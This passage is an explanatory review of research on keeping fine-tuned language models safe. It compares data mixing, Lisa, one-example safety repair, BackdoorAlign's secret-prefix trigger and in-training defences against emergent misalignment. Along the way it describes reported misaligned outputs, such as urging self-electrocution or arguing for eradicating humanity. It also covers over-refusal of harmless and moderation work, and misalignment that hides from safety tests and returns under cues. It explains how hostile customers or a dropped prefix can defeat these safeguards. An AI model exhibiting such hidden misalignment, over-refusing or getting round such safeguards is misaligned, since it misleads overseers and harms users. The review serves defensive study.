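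Format matching has other drawbacks. Models trained with it typically refused more XSTest prompts than models trained with plain mixing, though fewer than the original Llama-2, which refused 78%. The provider also has to rewrite its safety examples for every job. And because the rewriting model reads the customer's data, an attacker could write examples that make it produce harmful answers in place of the safe ones.

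### Alternating between the two datasets

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, keep the provider's data and the customer's data apart. (The same team wrote the survey of harmful fine-tuning discussed earlier.) In the default setting, the model trains for 100 steps on safety data, then for 900 on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. The difficulty is that 900 steps are enough to undo much of what the 100 taught. Lisa therefore adds a penalty to the loss in each phase:

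phase loss = loss on this phase's data + (ρ/2) × (distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase)²

The provider chooses ρ (rho), the strength of the penalty. Because the distance is squared, moving the weights twice as far quadruples the penalty. The penalty applies to the weights themselves, unlike a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues tested Lisa on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 training examples, of which 0% to 30% were harmful and the rest came from SST2, a sentiment dataset. They measured the share of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. The figures below are averages over five proportions of harmful data.

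| Training method | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Plain mixing | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternating, no penalty | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Lisa (alternating with penalty) | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| Penalty only, no safety data | 32.5% | 87.0% |

Most of the safety gain came from the penalty, which gave the safest model when used alone. But on its own it also kept the weights so close to their starting point that the model learned the task less well. Lisa itself reduced accuracy more on a harder task, GSM8K. Llama-2 fell from 22.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 17.9%, or about a fifth fewer correct answers, although Mistral-7B improved from 24.3% to 28.0%. Lisa added only about 8% to the training time.

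Lisa did not improve safety when the SST2 data contained nothing harmful. With Lisa, 34.9% of answers were unsafe, against 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues got a worse result for Lisa when they compared it with ordinary LoRA training on seven tasks. After training on harmless data, attacks succeeded up to 39% of the time against the Lisa models and 12–25% of the time against the LoRA models. When 30% of the data was harmful, Lisa was safer than LoRA. On Alpaca, for example, attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time against Lisa and 38.5% against LoRA.

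The safety data may be the cause. Huang and colleagues took their safety data from BeaverTails, the dataset that made models less safe in *DataRx*. If Hossain and colleagues used it too, they took a model that already refused well and trained it on worse refusals than its own. Whatever the cause, most customers' files presumably contain little or no harmful data, so a provider that applied Lisa to every job could end up with less safe models overall.

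### Repairing a finished model with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repair the model after the customer's training instead of changing that training. They train the finished model for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. They picked it from 256 candidates with a procedure meant to find the example that best restores the original model's behavior on harmful prompts while preserving what the model learned from the customer's data.

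In one test, researchers fine-tuned three open models to write database queries, with 100 harmful examples mixed into the data. The repair worked on all three models.

| Model | Harmful answers: original → tuned → repaired | Task score: tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% → 96.7% → 0.0% | 97.3 → 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% → 98.2% → 17.0% | 85.3 → 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% → 99.4% → 10.3% | 99.1 → 99.1 |

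Zhang and colleagues also used ten examples, OpenAI's minimum, to repair a GPT-4.1 model that they had tuned on the query data alone through OpenAI's service. Harmful answers fell from 12.4% to zero, and the task score went from 100.0 to 99.8. On Llama-2, the single example gave better safety and task performance than either Lisa or BackdoorAlign, which ties safety examples to a secret prefix.

Their explanation is that refusals of very different requests have similar gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights to lower the loss on each example. These gradients are concentrated in a small number of directions, so one refusal pushes the model almost the same way as hundreds would. This fits the suggestion in *DataShield* that a tuned model can still recognize harmful requests and has only become more willing to comply.

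The choice of example still matters. In a Llama-2 model that gave harmful answers 95.2% of the time, mixing in an example of a general refusal cut the rate to zero, but an example of refusing to write malware cut it only to 16.4%. Adding more examples made the models hardly any safer and noticeably worse at the task.

If these results hold up, the mixing ratio is a poor guide to how much a provider has changed a model. One safety example added to a customer's 5,000 training examples is 0.02% of the data, but it can reverse the model's answer to nearly every harmful request. A provider that disclosed only the percentage would make the change seem trivial.

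Zhang and colleagues measured harmful answers, performance on the customer's task, and general ability, but not overrefusal. Repeating one refusal ten times seems a likely way to cause it. In a related experiment, they moved a model's weights directly along the refusal direction. When they moved the weights too far, the model began refusing harmless requests and its task score dropped quickly.

### Measuring harm, overrefusal and the task together

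Li and colleagues count both overrefusal and compliance with harmful requests as drift from a model's original safety policy. Few of these experiments measure both along with performance on the customer's task. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) measures all three in models fine-tuned on harmless data and tested in several languages. It compares SafeGrad, a method that changes training updates when they conflict with safety, with simply mixing 47 refusal examples into the fine-tuning data.

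SafeGrad cut harmful answers in Korean by about 8 points relative to unprotected fine-tuning, with no detectable change in English overrefusal. Mixing in one copy of each of the 47 safety examples reduced harmful answers by about as much, and using five copies of each reduced them by a further 2.7 points. With either version of mixing, English overrefusal was about 5 points higher than with SafeGrad. The researchers detected no difference in task score, so a customer who checked only task performance would have missed the increase in overrefusal.

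Five copies caused no more overrefusal than one, which suggests that repeating a few examples does not have the same effect as adding new ones. But the comparison is tentative, because the refusal examples came from the benchmark the researchers also used for testing. In addition, a guard model (a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) did the scoring, and it may have responded partly to the stock phrases of a refusal.

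A provider can also train for both safety and helpfulness. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) restored safety in a small reasoning model with 30 prompts. They rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones helpfully, so refusing everything would have scored badly. The model became safer and largely kept its accuracy in math. This was a case study of one open model, and the method has yet to be tried on customers' jobs.

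### A hate-speech classifier

Unlike the tasks described so far, content moderation routinely involves harmful inputs. Suppose a forum operator submits 5,000 comments, each labeled "hateful" or "acceptable," to train a moderation model. The correct output for a vile comment is the single word "hateful." The provider adds 250 generic safety examples, some of which contain abuse of an ethnic group and end with "Sorry, I can't help with that." The model is now being trained both to label abusive text and to refuse similar text.

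If the operator puts the same instruction before every comment, the model can use it to tell the two cases apart. Without it, the model has much less information for distinguishing them and will probably answer some comments with refusals instead of labels.

Models sometimes refuse to work with hateful content even without extra safety training. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine images and text, reports that most models rarely refused to classify them, but one baseline refused 46 samples in one openly hateful category and 44 in another. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful text to remove the hate. They refused more often when the meaning was more toxic or when the target was a nationality, religion or political ideology. Swear words made little difference. A classifier with the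 same pattern of refusals would fail most often on the worst comments and protect some groups less well than others.

The operator could easily overlook the damage. Suppose the forum receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are hateful, and a classifier trained without the safety examples would catch 450 of those. With the safety examples, it refuses to label 30 of the 450, and the forum's software treats anything not labeled "hateful" as acceptable. The detection rate falls from 90% to 84%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, less than the losses in the table for Eiras and colleagues' method. These numbers are invented, but wherever hateful comments are rare, the detection rate will fall much more than overall accuracy.

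Format-matched examples might avoid the problem, but not if the provider puts a harmful request where the comment should go and attaches a refusal, because that would teach the model to refuse where it should give a label. A better method is to keep the hateful comment and change the instruction. The operator's file already contains many examples in which the instruction is to label a hateful comment and the answer is "hateful." The provider can add examples in the same layout in which the instruction is to write three more comments like it and the answer is a refusal, preferably with a reason and no stock apology. The model then has to learn to base refusals on the request, not on the presence of hateful text.

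This method works by changing an instruction, so it would not work for comments that come without one. But a model that answers every input with one of two words cannot do much harm, and may not need safety examples. To check, the provider could train the model without them, send it some harmful requests and a few hundred hateful comments that the operator had held back from training, and count the answers that are not labels.

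## BackdoorAlign: safety training tied to a secret prefix

BackdoorAlign deliberately uses the format mismatch that can weaken ordinary safety examples. During training, the provider puts a secret string of text, the prefix, before each safety example. It then puts the same prefix before every request to the finished model, so every request includes the cue the model learned to associate with refusing.

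Wang, Li and colleagues presented the method in *BackdoorAlign*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper. The name comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave only when a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. BackdoorAlign instead uses a secret prefix to trigger refusals. The customer must not know the prefix, because a hostile customer who knew it could write training data that stops it from triggering refusals.

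### How the prefix works

The provider starts with 11 harmful questions, one for each category of prohibited use in Qi and colleagues' test, and pairs each with a refusal. It draws 150 random tokens and puts them before the system prompt in each of these 11 examples. The customer's examples stay as they are. The loss is almost the same as in ordinary mixing:

total loss = loss on the customer's answers + loss on the safe answers, given the prefix

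Only the answers count towards the loss, so the model learns to respond to the prefix rather than write it. When the model is in use, the provider's server adds the prefix to every request, harmful or not.

Without a prefix, 100 harmful examples and 11 refusals teach the model opposite responses to similar requests, and it mostly follows the larger set. With the prefix, the model can fit both sets by refusing when the prefix is present and complying when it is absent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples even strengthen the link between the prefix and refusing, because they show the model what to do without the prefix. The model already refused harmful requests before the fine-tuning, so the 11 examples only have to link that behavior to the prefix.

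For the same reason, the model should still answer harmless requests normally when the prefix is added. The original model tends to refuse only harmful requests, and 11 examples are too few to teach it to refuse harmless ones.

The weak point in this argument is that the customer's own examples never contain the prefix, so every request to the finished model includes a cue that training paired only with refusals. That may not matter for a question about planets, but it could for a hate-speech classifier, where the prefix would come before comments that resemble the harmful questions in the safety examples. Wang and colleagues did not test such a task or measure overrefusal.

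### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They supplied both the customer's 100 harmful examples and the provider's safety examples. They then asked each model 275 harmful questions and counted the answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. GPT-4 also scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The last column gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions.

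| Model and training data | Answers without a refusal | Harmfulness score | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 3.3% | 1.11 | 51.2% |
| Llama-2, harmful data only | 94.9% | 4.68 | 51.1% |
| Llama-2, with 11 plain safety examples | 34.9% | 2.49 | 50.7% |
| Llama-2, with 11 prefixed safety examples | 3.6% | 1.22 | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 5.5% | 1.25 | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful data only | 75.6% | 4.86 | 69.8% |
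| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 11 plain safety examples | 60.0% | 4.55 | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 11 prefixed safety examples | 14.9% | 1.73 | 69.2% |

The prefix made a large difference on both models, although GPT-3.5 Turbo remained less safe than before fine-tuning. Its science accuracy fell by 13 points, but almost all of that loss came from the harmful data. On Llama-2, Wang and colleagues needed 300 examples without the prefix to get close to the result of 11 with it. The method also worked against the "obedient agent" attack, where the share of answers without a refusal fell from 89.5% to 0.4% on Llama-2 and from 48.7% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Science accuracy fell by 1.4 and 3.0 points, respectively.

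The researchers also tested two jobs that a real customer might submit, each with 1,000 examples. One trained Llama-2 to summarize conversations and the other to write database queries. With 100 harmful examples in the file, the summarizing model failed to refuse 72.0% of the harmful questions. Plain safety examples lowered this to 22.6% and prefixed ones to 10.6%. For the database model, the rate fell from 55.6% to 14.6% with plain examples and to 6.9% with prefixed ones. Task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.91 for queries.

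When the files contained nothing harmful, the tuned models failed to refuse only 6.6% and 8.7% of the questions, even without protection. The prefixed examples cut both figures to 0.7%, below the original model's 3.3%, and lowered each task score by 0.03. This test used 55 safety examples instead of 11, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024). So an honest customer would give up a little accuracy for a fairly small gain in safety.

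The main result probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. The 11 safety questions came from the same benchmark as the 275 test questions, though the two sets did not overlap. When a language model wrote the 11 questions instead, the share of Llama-2's answers without a refusal rose from 3.6% to 20.7%. Wang and colleagues also gave no error bars, because repeating the training would have cost too much.

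### Retests by other researchers

Three papers by other researchers have since compared the method with plain safety examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning. The studies used different tests and judges, so only figures in the same row are comparable. *Safe LoRA* (2024) and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) each propose a rival method. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues gave Llama-2 their own safety training before fine-tuning it.

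| Source, model and customer data | No safety examples | Plain | Prefixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe LoRA*, Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| *Safe LoRA*, Llama-2, Alpaca (harmless) | 86.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Hsiung and colleagues, Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | 64.0% | 44.3% | 27.3% |
| Hsiung and colleagues, Llama-2, Alpaca (harmless) | 32.3% | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Llama-2, math with 10% harmful data | 56.0% | 17.6% | 38.8% |
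| *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Qwen-2, same data | 30.0% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Gemma-2, same data | 50.0% | 2.8% | 4.8% |

Prefixed examples nearly always helped, but plain ones did better in five of the seven rows. This doesn't show that the prefix is useless, because the plain examples came from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, so the tests compare two sets of examples as well as two methods. Researchers who propose a rival method may also put less effort into tuning BackdoorAlign. Still, these tests did not reliably reproduce the large advantage reported in the original paper.

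The two Alpaca rows suggest that the number of examples has to grow with the size of the job. *Safe LoRA* used about 10 prefixed examples in a file of some 50,000, with almost no effect. Hsiung and colleagues used roughly 520, about 1% of a similar file, and got a much safer model. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that whether fine-tuning plants a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Even if that holds for refusals, 10 examples were too few here, so a provider could not promise every customer that 11 would be enough.

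The math results also cast doubt on the claim that ordinary tasks are unaffected. Qwen-2 answered 66.4% of the test questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 63.0% with plain safety examples and only 54.6% with prefixed ones. Gemma-2's scores, in the same order, were 69.8%, 76.2% and 65.0%. One possible cause, which nobody tested, is that the models were trained on math without the prefix but used with it. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, however, prefixed examples lowered the score for summaries by less than a point.

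### Control of the prompt

The protection depends on the prefix being present whenever the model is used. When Wang and colleagues removed it from their protected Llama-2 model, the share of harmful questions the model failed to refuse rose from 3.6% to 26.2%, only somewhat lower than the 34.9% they got with safety examples that had no prefix.

The method therefore fails if the provider hands over the weights, because a customer who runs the model on its own machines can leave the prefix out. The weights might also reveal the prefix. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that researchers could recover short planted triggers from the weights of small fine-tuned models, although a string of 150 random tokens may be harder to recover.

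A hosted service can add the prefix to every request, but someone has to pay for the extra tokens each time. If a forum's comments average 50 tokens, the prefix makes each input four times as long, not counting any instructions. If the extra tokens appear on the customer's bill, they could reveal that the provider is adding something.

The provider also has to make sure the prefix is always included. If a software fault dropped it, users would get the less safe version of the model, and a safety test run with the prefix in place would not detect the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with other safety measures, which can make a model look safe in ordinary tests even though it still behaves badly when the context contains particular cues.

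### A hidden trigger in the customer's model

A customer who pays for a fine-tuned model would not normally expect it to contain a hidden trigger. BackdoorAlign's trigger has a benign purpose, but the customer cannot verify that. A provider could use the same procedure to make the model recommend the provider's own products, and a customer who didn't know the prefix would have trouble telling the difference.

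Planted triggers have other legitimate uses. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe LoRA-FP, which uses them as fingerprints so that developers can show that a model is theirs. A customer might well accept a safety trigger or a fingerprint if the provider explained it, so the stronger objection is to planting one without telling the customer.

An undisclosed trigger could also cause a false alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for triggers and needs no prior information about what they are or what they do. In one test on six models with a hidden trigger for writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of them. A security team that found a string of random tokens controlling its company's model would reasonably suspect an attack.

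Removing the trigger might be difficult too. *Conditional misalignment* cites an experiment in which triggered malicious behavior survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. A planted refusal may be easier to remove, since the model learns it from only a few examples, but a customer could not count on that.

### A secret key or a secret practice

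A provider that uses BackdoorAlign must keep the prefix secret, but it can disclose that it uses the method. Cryptographers generally design systems to stay secure even when an opponent knows everything except the key, and a provider could do the same, with the prefix as the key.

The secret prefix is practically impossible to guess, and would be even if it were only 10 tokens long. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible 150-token prefixes has 676 digits. Wang and colleagues chose 150 tokens because the model refused more reliably as the prefix got longer, up to about that length.

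The BackdoorAlign paper describes the method and includes the prefix used in its experiments. A provider that adopted the method would need a new secret prefix but could disclose everything else. In a general notice, it could state that it adds safety examples with a secret prefix to fine-tuning jobs and puts the prefix before every request. For each job, it could disclose the number of examples, the length of the prefix and the measured effect on the customer's task. The provider could also generate a new prefix for each job after receiving the customer's file, so that no customer could design training data to counteract it.

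Announcing the practice would help hostile customers plan around it, but they can already read about the method, and a careful attacker would assume that the provider has some defense. There is also no good reason to think that such defenses stop determined attackers. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) tested attacks by hostile customers on a provider that combined screening, defensive training of this kind and a final audit, and the large majority of attempts succeeded.

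The prefix may not need to be secret if customers are honest. A customer who weakens a model's safeguards by accident is not trying to defeat the prefix, so a provider worried mainly about accidents could use a readable one and show it to the customer. Wang and colleagues replaced the random tokens with readable text and still got most of the benefit. The model failed to refuse 7.6% of the harmful questions with Llama-2's published default system prompt as the prefix, and 7.3% with a safety prompt written by GPT-4. The random prefix gave 3.6%, a difference of about 10 answers out of 275.

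## Five ways to prevent broad misalignment during training

BackdoorAlign and most of the mixing methods are meant to keep a tuned model refusing harmful requests. But fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless requests. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity.

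Wrong advice can cause broad misalignment too, not just insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When they asked a GPT-4o model tuned on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for providers that rely on screening, because subtle errors are harder to catch. However, when they trained on text written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary customers may therefore rarely encounter the problem.

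*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tests five methods that a provider could add to customers' fine-tuning jobs to prevent broad misalignment.

### The five additions

The KL penalty discourages the tuned model from changing its predictions:

total loss = task loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

For each token of the customer's answers, the training program compares the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to every possible token. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the original model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.51 if the tuned model gives them 50% each, and about 1.76 if it gives them 10% and 90%. The penalty needs no extra data, and with LoRA the provider can get the original model's probabilities by switching off the learned correction. But it penalizes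 useful changes as well as harmful ones.

The feature-space penalty, known as LDIFS, applies the same idea to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

total loss = task loss + λ × (distance between the two models' activations)²

The third method uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find the one for "evil," Kaczér and colleagues gave a model the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. They kept the answers that fitted the prompts and took the difference:

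evil vector = average activations under the evil prompt − average activations under the helpful prompt

They then added this vector, multiplied by a strength α (alpha), to the activations of one layer throughout the customer's training. The reasoning is that the vector already pushes the model towards evil, so training on the harmful data doesn't have to build that push into the weights. The provider removes the vector when training ends.

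Inoculation prompting similarly uses a prompt that calls for the unwanted behavior during training and is left out afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues replaced the default system prompt with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." The finished model still often used capitals but replied in English. The researchers think the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The method is close to BackdoorAlign in reverse, since it ties bad behavior to a prompt that should be absent when the model is in use.

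The fifth method, interleaving, adds ordinary conversations to the customer's data. Most of the earlier mixing studies added refusals, but Kaczér and colleagues added helpful answers to harmless requests, from a public dataset called WildGuardMix. In the simple version they chose the examples at random. In the better version they chose examples that misaligned models find much harder to predict than an aligned model does:

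score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

The losses are averages per token, and ε (epsilon) is a small constant that keeps a very low loss under the aligned model from inflating the score. Ignoring ε, an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned models scores 0.5. If the second loss is 1.1, it scores 0.1. A model that drifts towards misalignment gets worse at predicting the high-scoring answers, so training on them counteracts the drift.

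To calculate the scores, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained several misaligned models, without using the harmful dataset they were about to defend against. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made models answer general questions incoherently more often. The researchers therefore dropped answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

### Results on harmful data

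Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each job used one of four datasets, containing either insecure code or harmful legal, medical or security advice. Other language models had written the answers and filtered them so that the harm was not obvious. Each job had 5,400 training examples, so adding 5% meant about 270 more.

They then asked each model 24 general questions (eight questions in three formats each) and 30 questions from the domain it had trained on. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

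| Addition to the training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before fine-tuning) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-space penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
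| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The persona vector reduced broad misalignment by 96.6% on average, and selected interleaving reduced it by 94.3%. The feature-space penalty had essentially no effect. Each score comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the two leading methods could easily be due to chance. The gap between them and the inoculation prompt is probably too large to be due to chance.

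Adding more data reduced misalignment further. With 1% selected data, or 54 examples, 9.6% of the general answers were still misaligned. With 50%, only 0.2% were. Choosing the examples carefully helped mainly with coherence. When Kaczér and colleagues added 20% random data, 29.6% of the general answers were incoherent, compared with 12.8% for the same amount of selected data.

The ranking changed in the 32-billion-parameter model, which is probably a better guide to what a commercial provider would see. Without any addition, 30.3% of its general answers were misaligned. The persona vector reduced this to 0.6%. Interleaving 5% selected data reduced it only to 4.5%, hardly better than the 5.2% with random interleaving, and reaching 0.3% took 50% selected data. A provider of large models might therefore have to add much more than the 5% that Kaczér and colleagues recommend.

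Inoculation prompting, however, worked better on the larger model, leaving 4.5% of its general answers misaligned, as few as selected interleaving did. Tan and colleagues had also found that a nearly identical prompt almost eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. The method depends on the model understanding what the prompt describes, which may be why larger models do better with it.

All these rates depend on how they are measured. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies of emergent misalignment reuse the original paper's small question set and fixed thresholds, and that results change with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. When Kaczér and colleagues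 repeated part of their own scoring with GPT-4o as the judge, the ranking of the methods stayed the same, though the absolute numbers could shift.

Text questions can also miss misalignment in models that accept images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give racist answers about photographs of faces. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 41 on unrelated text questions and 71 on unrelated questions about images.

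### What harmless jobs would lose

Because a provider would probably apply these methods to every job, Kaczér and colleagues also tested them on three harmless tasks.

The first was arithmetic with altered symbols. At one level, "+" and "×" swap meanings, so "4 + 2" equals 8. The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was reinforcement learning on GSM8K math problems with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of correct answers. The arithmetic column gives the range over three levels of altered symbols.

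| Addition to the training | Altered arithmetic | Faroese questions | Math, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before fine-tuning) | 0–1% | 0% | 66.3% |
| None | 30–38% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0–1% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Feature-space penalty | 29–38% | 39.5% | – |
| Persona vector | 32–39% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 34–38% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 29–38% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
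| Interleaving, selected | 33–38% | 40.3% | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the altered symbols. It did well on normal arithmetic (48.2%, against 37.0% without the penalty), so the difficulty lay in giving answers that were very unlikely under the original model. Kaczér and colleagues warn that a provider using this penalty by default might disappoint customers with unusual tasks. One example might be a company that uses familiar codes or symbols in its own way. The penalty did no harm in Faroese, so it is unclear how common such tasks are.

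A weaker penalty preserved more of what the model learned but prevented less misalignment. At λ = 0.1, the value used for these results, the 7-billion-parameter model gave few misaligned answers to general questions. At λ = 0.03, it kept most of what it had learned from the harmful datasets, but after training on bad legal advice, 18.4% of its general answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without any penalty.

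The persona vector failed in reinforcement learning. At the strength used in the other tests, accuracy fell to 38.3%, well below where the model had started. At a fifth of that strength, accuracy was 66.0%, so the training did not improve it. This is probably because a model with the evil vector applied rarely produces good answers, which leaves the grader little to reward. Each figure is an average of three runs on 100 test questions. Results varied a lot between runs, but by much less than the 52-point loss.

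The math test measured only how well the model learned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment when the grader rewards bad advice, but Kaczér and colleagues did not test whether interleaving prevents it in that setting. For reinforcement fine-tuning, there is therefore evidence that interleaving doesn't impair learning, but none that it prevents emergent misalignment.

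Some additions helped the customer. The persona vector raised average accuracy on the Faroese questions from 40.7% to 48.9% across five runs. Kaczér and colleagues can't fully explain this, but suggest the vector may reduce overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning from them.

Inoculation prompting raises a particular worry for harmless jobs, because the provider would be telling a model that it is evil while showing it good answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with prompts that asked for specific faults the data did not contain. They found no significant loss of task performance in any setting, although one model trained on Reddit discussions got worse at following instructions. The method was also sensitive to wording. In one test, changing "Behave as if the above solution is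 correct" to "Respond as if..." made the prompt much less effective.

None of the methods requires much computing time. The KL penalty and the inoculation prompt add almost nothing to the training time, and computing a persona vector takes less than one hour on a single graphics processor. Interleaving 5% more data makes training about 5% longer. For selected interleaving, the provider must also score the candidate examples once. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates would take 0.7 processor-hours, compared with 80 processor-hours for running 100 typical fine-tuning jobs.

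### Harmful answers in the customer's own domain

Kaczér and colleagues count it as a success when the customer's narrow behavior survives, even if that behavior is bad. Selected interleaving did best by this standard. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the harmful medical data gave misaligned answers to 51.7% of medical questions without any added safeguard and 52.4% with selected interleaving.

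They justify this by calling narrow misalignment "relatively harmless." It is also a reasonable test of precision, because a method that leaves even a bad lesson intact will probably leave useful ones intact too. And some customers have good reasons to teach a model bad behavior. A company that teaches secure programming might want a model that writes flawed code for students to fix.

But dangerous medical advice can still harm the person who follows it. A provider that added selected interleaving would get a model that behaves well in general conversation and gives harmful answers to half of all medical questions. Screening could easily miss the harm in the training data because it was subtle. The model would also pass a safety test made up of general questions. Without the interleaved data, the provider would at least have seen from the model's strange answers to such questions that something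 was wrong with the file. So a provider that adds this kind of data has more reason to test the model in the customer's own domain, much as Egler and colleagues' auditing agent does when it adapts its questions to the training data.

A provider that also wants to stop the narrow harm might prefer the persona vector. In the larger model, it cut misaligned medical answers from 64.3% to 3.2% and misaligned legal answers from 31.3% to 0.9%, but insecure code only from 56.7% to 46.3%. Kaczér and colleagues treat suppressing the narrow harm as a drawback, because the model fails to learn what the customer's data teaches. In their overall ranking, they put fidelity to that data ahead of the provider's own rules.

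### Misalignment that comes back

The most serious objection comes from *Conditional misalignment*, which tested interleaving and inoculation prompting on larger models. Both can hide misalignment without removing it.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data, the rate rose to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without the prompt and 43.3% with it.

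The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Another set of models were trained on a mix of normal recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

This matters a lot for fine-tuning services because customers mostly use a tuned model on inputs that resemble its training data, such as coding prompts for a coding assistant. The cues that bring the misalignment back are therefore likely to appear in the customer's application but not in the provider's general safety test. Kaczér and colleagues report a single average over their 24 questions, so their results don't show how much misalignment such cues brought back in their models.

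Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an evil system prompt, it gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" they made the claim in up to 90% of answers, depending on the training run.

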